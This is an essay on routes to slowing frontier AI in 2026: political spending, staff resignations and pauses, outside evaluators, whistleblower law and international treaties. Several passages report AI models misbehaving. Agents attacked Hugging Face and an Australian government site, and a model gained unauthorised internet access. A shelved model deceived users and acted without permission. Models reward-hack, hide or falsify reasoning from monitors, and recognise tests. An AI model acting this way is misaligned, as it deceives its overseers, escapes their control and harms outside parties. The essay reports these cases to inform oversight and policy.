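Although 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, they could give the same answer for any number of other issues. This may be why AI ranked much lower in David Shor's September comparison. The exit polls are good evidence that supporting the AI industry has become a political risk, but they don't show how many votes changed because of AI.

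### The objections to Public First

Anthropic's critics say it wants regulation to hold back competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), while the company says its safety concerns are genuine. Either way, its interests differ from the public's on at least some questions. A company that builds frontier models can support audits and still oppose a ban. Anthropic's October proposal to Congress was much weaker than the leading bills, and Public First campaigns for safeguards rather than an end to the race to superintelligence. Campaigners who want a ban would need a different network or have to hope that members of Congress who vote for audits will later support one.

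Spending can also make AI safety look like one party's cause. Public First has tried to prevent this by supporting Republicans. In February it began running ads for Senators Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). The ads praised Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Ricketts's support for limits on chip exports to China, so they gave neither senator any reason to vote for a frontier safety bill. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and would leave the Senate if she won.

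Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is a more encouraging example. Public First supported her, and two weeks after the election she became the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act. She was already interested in testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so the network may have picked a sympathetic member. Even so, helping her keep her seat could be worth more than electing another Democrat, since a safety bill will need Republican votes to pass and many more to override a veto.

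Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". This favours his side, because 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. Public First has to help build a coalition across both parties, which its opponents can prevent just by keeping enough Republicans out.

The winners of the next congressional elections, in November 2028, will take office in January 2029, which is too late if Coxon's dates are right. Until then, new spending can work mainly by making current members think about their next primary. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028 and still has just over $20 million.

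## Action by company staff and outside evaluators

A frontier company can stop training a model within a day, while even a Congress that supports AI safety needs months to pass a bill. Perhaps a few hundred people train the strongest models, test them and decide when to release them, and they are hard to replace. They can delay a release, refuse some of the work, warn the public or resign. Pressure from staff helped slow both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, usually for weeks rather than months.

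### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Four months later, on 8 September, he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

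He objected to the race among AI companies, which he thought would push any of them into cutting corners on oversight. He wanted the companies to coordinate, even if that required "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him. He did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a danger, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

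People had good reasons to take him seriously. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which a slowdown could make less valuable. Two senior colleagues then publicly supported him without resigning. Besides giving his 10% estimate, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

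Coxon's post had 153 million views in 36 hours, by Common Dreams' count. That many views would have cost ControlAI about $1.4 million at YouTube's average advertising price. Earlier resignations did not get this much attention. In February, an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns the same week, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Coxon had the advantage of speaking less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and of leaving the company with the best reputation for safety. The next person to resign may get much less attention.

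The post's effect on policy is less clear. Within days Amodei published his plan for slowing development, and Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. But OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, so the companies were already moving in that direction. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban the week before. A critic quoted by Common Dreams said the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months.

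Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and far more people did it. On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. People who were still building frontier models, including OpenAI's chief scientist, could sign comfortably because the letter called only for the ability to slow down. Even so, Nolan thinks the letter was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic moved to pause some training that summer. The incidents the companies were investigating were probably a bigger reason.

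### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

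The model had improved in another respect, becoming less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between the two. Developers want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are there to stop it. OpenAI's agents had been very persistent when they attacked Hugging Face.

The company stopped this release because its staff had a test, it had a standard, and someone with authority accepted the result. Nobody had to resign or talk to a journalist. The decision was harder because OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it often launches products, was the next day.

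But the decision did little to slow the company down. OpenAI said it would work on making later models safer, and expected them to be more capable. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Shelving a model also does not undo what the company learned by training it.

OpenAI's other stops that summer and autumn were temporary. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, according to its account of preparing the first Astra model. In August it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in that model, so it paused some internal work while it improved security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In September a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company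 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Some frontier training | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run | OpenAI |
| 7 August | Some internal work on Astra | Not stated, but Astra was public by 8 September | The Next Web, Nolan |
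| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | IT之家 |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with a successor in November | Mint |

Each pause ended once OpenAI was satisfied it had fixed enough of the problem. Together the pauses added up to far less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, but they gave engineers time to repair specific faults. A legislature could not have ordered any of these pauses so quickly.

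### Refusing the work

An employee who refuses a task alone usually just gets a different task, but large groups have more power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 pressure from OpenAI's staff helped persuade Greg Brockman to drop his second donation to Leading the Future.

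Staff can also use this power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to gain from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

A refusal at one company may only move the work to another. Palantir took over much of Project Maven. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude, and the Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The same thing could happen if researchers at only one company refused to work on self-improving AI, so they would need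 colleagues at several companies to refuse at the same time. The July letter suggests that many of those colleagues share their worries, though signing a request to the government is a much smaller step than going on strike.

### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

By November some staff had moved beyond objecting to particular releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

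This has two technical causes. First, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to get the reward. Second, researchers have relied on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitor.

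An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited its delay in training a recent model. Neither company's answer included a commitment to stop.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees agree with them or how closely those employees work with the models. But their account fits with what Hubinger and Marks had already written under their own names, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception.

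Some staff suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only limited access to what they can do. That would stop criminals from using them, but unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic has used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

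Politicians quickly responded with statements. Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the next year "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony under oath would let lawmakers question the claims properly, but the employees would have to give up their anonymity, at least to Congress.

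### What companies promise about stopping

"Critical" is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal.

The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the best evidence that a voluntary promise can restrain a company. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The April 2025 version of the framework also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection, which is when competitive pressure to do so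 would be strongest.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that the company now promised to delay development only if it thought it was both leading the AI race and facing a significant risk of catastrophe. In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

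Companies' plans for dealing with an escaped model are even less detailed. According to the design firm ZURB, an organisation called Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published containment plans. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Companies have a legal reason to stay vague, because a customer or regulator could treat a broken specific promise as deceptive marketing.

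OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The company now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This makes a promise to stop more enforceable than it was in 2023, but it also gives companies another reason to promise less.

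### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators test whether a company's models are as safe as the company believes. The nonprofit METR studies how well AI agents can work on their own and whether people could control them. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. The institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

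Evaluators mostly depend on the companies for access. A company can decide which models they see, how early and for how long, and it doesn't have to invite back an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it. Altman has promised evaluators access close to an employee's. That would be a large improvement, because they could then examine models and training methods that the company has no plans to release.

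When evaluators find a fault, they can tell the company and often the public, but they cannot order anyone to stop. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The review led to a real improvement within weeks, but OpenAI wanted at the time to show that it was taking the problem seriously. The audit bills before Congress would help most with a company that did not want to cooperate.

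Outside testing carries its own risks. An independent testing company made the setup mistake that let one of Meta's models hack another company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in actual use, and evaluators need ways to check for this without relying on the model's own account.

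### Whether the law protects staff who speak out

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

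This would probably not have protected Coxon, because he worked on pretraining, described a general danger rather than a specific one, and addressed the public. An employee who spoke to Mills would also be addressing the public. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal, and building a superintelligence is legal.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by protecting AI workers across the country who report substantial dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop employers from making workers waive that protection. Anthropic's employees also gained some protection when the company went public, because federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could cover an employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about how dangerous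 its models were.

Employees may stay quiet for financial reasons even when the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after *Vox* reported it. Unvested shares still give staff a reason to stay and say little, and no whistleblower law compensates someone who chooses to leave.

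### Research that could pay off within 18 months

Staff can also lower the risk by making models easier to control. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model's neural network. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team would put less effort into seeking a complete explanation of how models work and concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

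Lindsey wrote that a complete explanation had proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors could help with the problem Mills's sources described, because they read a model's internal activity and so might detect when its written account of its reasoning is misleading.

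Monitoring at OpenAI improved in about two months without legislation, which shows how quickly this kind of work can help. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days, and OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face raised the alarm. In September, its new monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes. The September incident was an easier test because it was much smaller, and the model only queried a public chatbot.

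Eighteen months after Lindsey's announcement is June 2028. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would start six months later than that, in December 2028. This timing is a strong argument for a skilled researcher who expects superintelligence soon to do technical work rather than campaign.

But a better monitor protects people only if companies use it and act on its warnings, and a company with a better monitor may feel safe enough to train a more dangerous model. The 18-month programme would not stop a competitor that ignored it. Laws and research can support each other, since a regulator could require every developer to use a working monitor. Few campaigners could do interpretability research instead, so the choice between the two matters mostly to people with technical training and to donors who could fund either.

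### Whether to work at a frontier company

People who fear extinction disagree about whether to take jobs at the companies they are worried about. Those in favour say the companies will build frontier models anyway, so it is better if some of their staff are worried. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view, because it depended on researchers who knew what to test for and a safety head who could act on the results. Employees can also study models that nobody outside can use, and they find out about dangers months before the public does. People took Coxon's warning seriously because he had worked at both companies.

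The main objection to working at an AI company is that employees speed up development. This is clearest for Coxon's old job, pretraining research, which aims to make models more capable. Safety staff can speed up development too, because fixing a model's faults lets the company sell it sooner. If the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, a new employee speeds up development less but also has less influence.

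Working at a company can also change how people judge it. Their income, shares and friendships come to depend on its success, and confidentiality limits what they can tell outsiders. According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic justify racing by saying that no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that this thinking sometimes became "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Employees of every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of the companies will slow down.

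Marks's remark that senior staff are the most worried gives some support to both sides. It suggests that people who know the technology best take the danger seriously, and that worried people can rise to positions of influence. But those people have kept building the technology, and pressure from investors may make it harder for them to stop now that Anthropic is a public company and OpenAI is preparing to go public.

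Whether to join an AI company depends a good deal on the job. Someone who works on containment or monitoring has a reasonable case for joining, while someone who improves a model's general abilities adds to the danger now and can only hope to make up for it later. Working as an outside evaluator is a compromise for people with the right skills, since they can examine frontier models without a financial stake in the developer. Evaluators see less than employees do, but they are much freer to publish what they find.

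## International agreements and coalitions of states

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic restrained only those two companies, and an American law would have little power over developers in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, they expect that another country would catch up within a couple of years. Campaigners who want a lasting ban therefore need a treaty, or a group of countries strong enough to impose a ban on the others. In late 2026, the American government opposes any global controls on AI.

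### Why a country might not stop alone

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the problem to a game between two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most mental work. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The country that finishes first gets a larger prize, but if either one accelerates, both face the expected harm from a catastrophe.

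As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a country and finishing second is worth 20. A careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating rival, and if both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. Each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, so a 5% chance of one is an expected loss of 10 for each country, and a 20% chance is an expected loss of 40.

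| What the countries do | Payoffs if the chance of catastrophe is 5% | Payoffs if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the careful one | 44 for that country, −4 for the careful one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by being careful, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country facing a careful rival does better by being careful too, because it gets 60 instead of 44. The better response to a careful rival changes at 12%, where the expected loss from catastrophe (24) equals the gain from accelerating.

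In this model, a treaty becomes stable if leaders in both countries believe the risk is high enough, because neither side then gains by breaking it. This gives some support to ControlAI's practice of talking to politicians about extinction. But stopping alone never benefits a country, however high the risk, because it still faces the whole danger and will probably lose the race as well. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of situation a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. The model is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats one country racing as no less dangerous than two, when a country that stopped might give its rival less reason to hurry.

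Abraham and colleagues also tried a version with many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. In the 5% case, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful as long as doing so earns each of them about 1.6 more per round than accelerating would. At 50%, the difference has to be 14. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI is still some way off. Even an advantage of 1.6 may be optimistic, because companies that develop faster usually have better products to sell in the meantime.

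### Why fear may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race that is already under way, in which each country assumes that if it does not deploy AGI, its rival will. In such a race, the size of the catastrophe does not affect a country's decision about whether to deploy.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, the winner takes a prize of 40, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Each country again loses 200 in a catastrophe. The country that deploys expects 32 from the prize, minus 40 for the risk and 10 for the cost, which is a loss of 18. The country that waits gets no prize but still faces the risk, so it expects to lose 40. Deploying is the better choice even though it brings an expected loss. If each country loses 400 in a catastrophe instead, the expected loss is 58 from deploying and 80 from waiting, so deploying is still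 better by 22.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, and doubling the harm from a catastrophe extends it to 112.5. The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each country thinks its own system is safer. If a country gives its own system an 80% chance of success and its rival's 70%, the apparent benefit of deploying first rises by another 20, and by more if the catastrophe would be worse. Coxon heard the same argument from Anthropic staff.

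The RAND model and Tan's reach different conclusions because both countries can choose to be careful in the RAND game, while in Tan's a country that waits lets the other go first. Warning leaders about extinction should therefore help if they believe their rival can be stopped, and might make them hurry if they don't. Inspections can provide that reassurance, although Tan points out that they could set off a last-minute sprint by revealing that a rival has nearly finished.

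Tan would change the rewards instead. In the example, promising the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. A deposit that a country would lose if it deployed an uncertified system would also help, but it would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan accepts is impossible.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments overestimate the benefits of winning a race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The paper then lowers the score for a mutual race to 1 because haste increases several dangers. For example, a country afraid of losing might start a preventive war, or whoever controls an obedient AGI might use it to seize power. Solving the technical problem of alignment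 would not remove either danger.

They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country slightly ahead may not be able to dominate a rival slightly behind, and the rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centre before the lead grew.

With these scores, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, and if a rival races, racing beats restraint by 1 to 0. The scores by themselves therefore give a country no reason to hold back. The argument also depends on two claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supported the second claim by arguing in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun and that China did not seem to be pursuing one. It became harder to claim that the United States was not racing after Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the country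 was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more convincing when they warn that a government that announces a race gives its rivals a reason to join in.

### What a treaty would prohibit

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, have written a full treaty of fifteen articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's version is useful because it gives exact limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out article by article.

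The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are very strict. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on GPT-4's scale.

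A limit on computing power would not be effective for long by itself. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing power today, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It would allow work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

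The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But AI agents now do a growing share of this work, and inspectors can't interview them all. Scher and colleagues anticipated that once AI can do much of its own development, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. In November 2025 they thought their treaty would be enough if governments adopted it then, but that looks less certain a year later.

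### Finding and inspecting the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every advanced chip as it left.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Governments would have to combine sales records, electricity use, tips from employees and their own spying. MIRI's proposed treaty would require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups pose little danger separately. The treaty also restricts research on training across scattered sites, because someone could try to link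 many small groups together.

A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model at a monitored site would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and a new international technical body could stop it after it had started.

| Step | Could inspectors do it now? |
|---|---|
| Count new chips at the factory | Yes, if governments let them in |
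| Find chips already in use | Partly, with no guarantee of finding them all |
| Check a data centre in person | Probably, with continuous access to the chips |
| Check remotely what a chip is doing | No, the technology is at an early stage |
| Detect forbidden research | Only indirectly, through interviews, whistleblowers and spying |

This paragraph draws on Scher and colleagues' account of verification methods. Inspectors most lack permission to enter data centres. Remote checks would make a treaty easier to accept, because a government could show compliance without letting foreign officials work in its data centres every day. But even good remote technology would not help with chips that nobody had found.

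### Violators and latecomers

A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. An executive council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up its hardware or call for sanctions. If everything else failed, or in an emergency, members could hack or use military force against a site where someone was building superintelligence. They would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage and end the attack once the work had stopped.

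These rules would work better against a small country than against the United States or China. The council would start with only these two members and decide unanimously, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. If one did, the other could only leave the treaty, resume the AI race or use force.

Some strategists would rely on the threat of force even without a treaty. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, countries would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but worry about mistakes. If a government wrongly believed that a rival's data centre was training a forbidden system, it might fire missiles at the centre and start a nuclear war. Regular inspections would make that mistake less likely.

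Other countries could join the treaty later, and the council could admit some of them as members. MIRI hopes that security and access to permitted AI would attract most governments. Those that refused would face sanctions. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and the others would use that year to make sure it could not build superintelligence. China or the United States seems unlikely to cooperate with such efforts after deciding to leave.

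### Superpowers first or middle powers first

MIRI proposes a staged approach that would start with the United States and China. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack targets such as power grids, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next they would set up secure lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs. They would agree on binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. In September 2026 the two governments discussed a small step in this direction, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

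ControlAI has designed an international agreement that could start without either superpower. It relies on middle powers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as places that have no frontier AI developer but can influence how companies deploy their models. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

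Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and gradually increase them until that country was economically isolated. In an extreme case, they would claim a right to self-defence. ControlAI hopes that as the group grew, each superpower would see joining as a way to isolate the other.

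The population requirement would be hard to meet without India. The European Union and Britain together produce about a fifth of the world's output but have only about 6% of its people. Adding India would raise their share of the population to nearly a quarter. Otherwise, the group would need many other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

More than 30 Canadian lawmakers already support ControlAI, and they could press their government to join. But lawmakers can sign a statement far more easily than a government can cut off trade in AI with the United States.

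Critics of this route say only Washington matters. American companies build most frontier models, and the United States could threaten or reward the coalition's members one at a time until some of them left. Brookings points out that middle powers cannot come close to matching the superpowers' spending on AI. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. In June, Anthropic had to suspend its best models because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply with an order barring foreigners from using them. Any country that relies on American AI could lose access just as suddenly.

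Supporters reply that the coalition would not have to match American spending if it controlled what American companies need. MIRI argues that a group controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce a ban even if some countries didn't join. Potential members include the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so it is very unlikely to join a coalition against American companies. ControlAI's supporters accept that the plan would need heavy penalties for countries that leave, and that governments would have to be thoroughly convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone.

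Miotti has since described something between the two routes. He wants strong countries, including the United States, to ban superintelligence at home and sign agreements with one another, then use their control of chips to stop everyone else. He does not want a global regulator. This plan avoids a confrontation with the United States, but little can happen until it agrees.

Middle powers are therefore unlikely to force a ban on the United States by 2028. They could still usefully prepare for one by training inspectors, testing ways to monitor data centres and agreeing on a text that a more willing American government could sign. Pressing for this preparation may be the most useful work available to campaigners in those countries.

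### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 23 September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing models (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

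President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said "We will only encourage superintelligence", but he was announcing that official documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". Common Dreams thought he did not know the technical meaning of "superintelligence". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global bodies.

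Trump sounded a little more flexible in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He seems willing to accept some domestic safeguards but has shown no interest in a treaty that limits training.

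China sounds more open to a treaty than the United States but has committed to very little. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the council that countries should cooperate more closely, improve regulation and emergency response, and give "equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. None of that requires China to slow down, and China risks little by supporting global governance while the United States refuses it. We would learn whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres only if an American government made a serious offer.

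Britain rejected a ban at home but wants international rules. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the AI executives were right to warn that companies could not prevent disaster by themselves. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Miliband promised to make control of AI central to its discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain's presidency is probably the best opportunity for campaigners in the coming year.

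Middle powers can have a reason to demand rules for foreign AI developers even if their leaders doubt that AI could cause extinction. For example, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and accessed private files.

### How long treaties take

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took 13 years to sign the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. They moved much faster after May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and signed the treaty 28 months later.

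By then the treaty had several advantages. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes and supported international limits. The American government wanted a treaty. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Its first version required members to cut CFCs by only about half, and in 1990 they agreed to a full phase-out.

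The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came even sooner after a crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they signed one less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections that a ban on those would have needed. They also went ahead without France and China, which both tested weapons in the atmosphere later in the 1960s.

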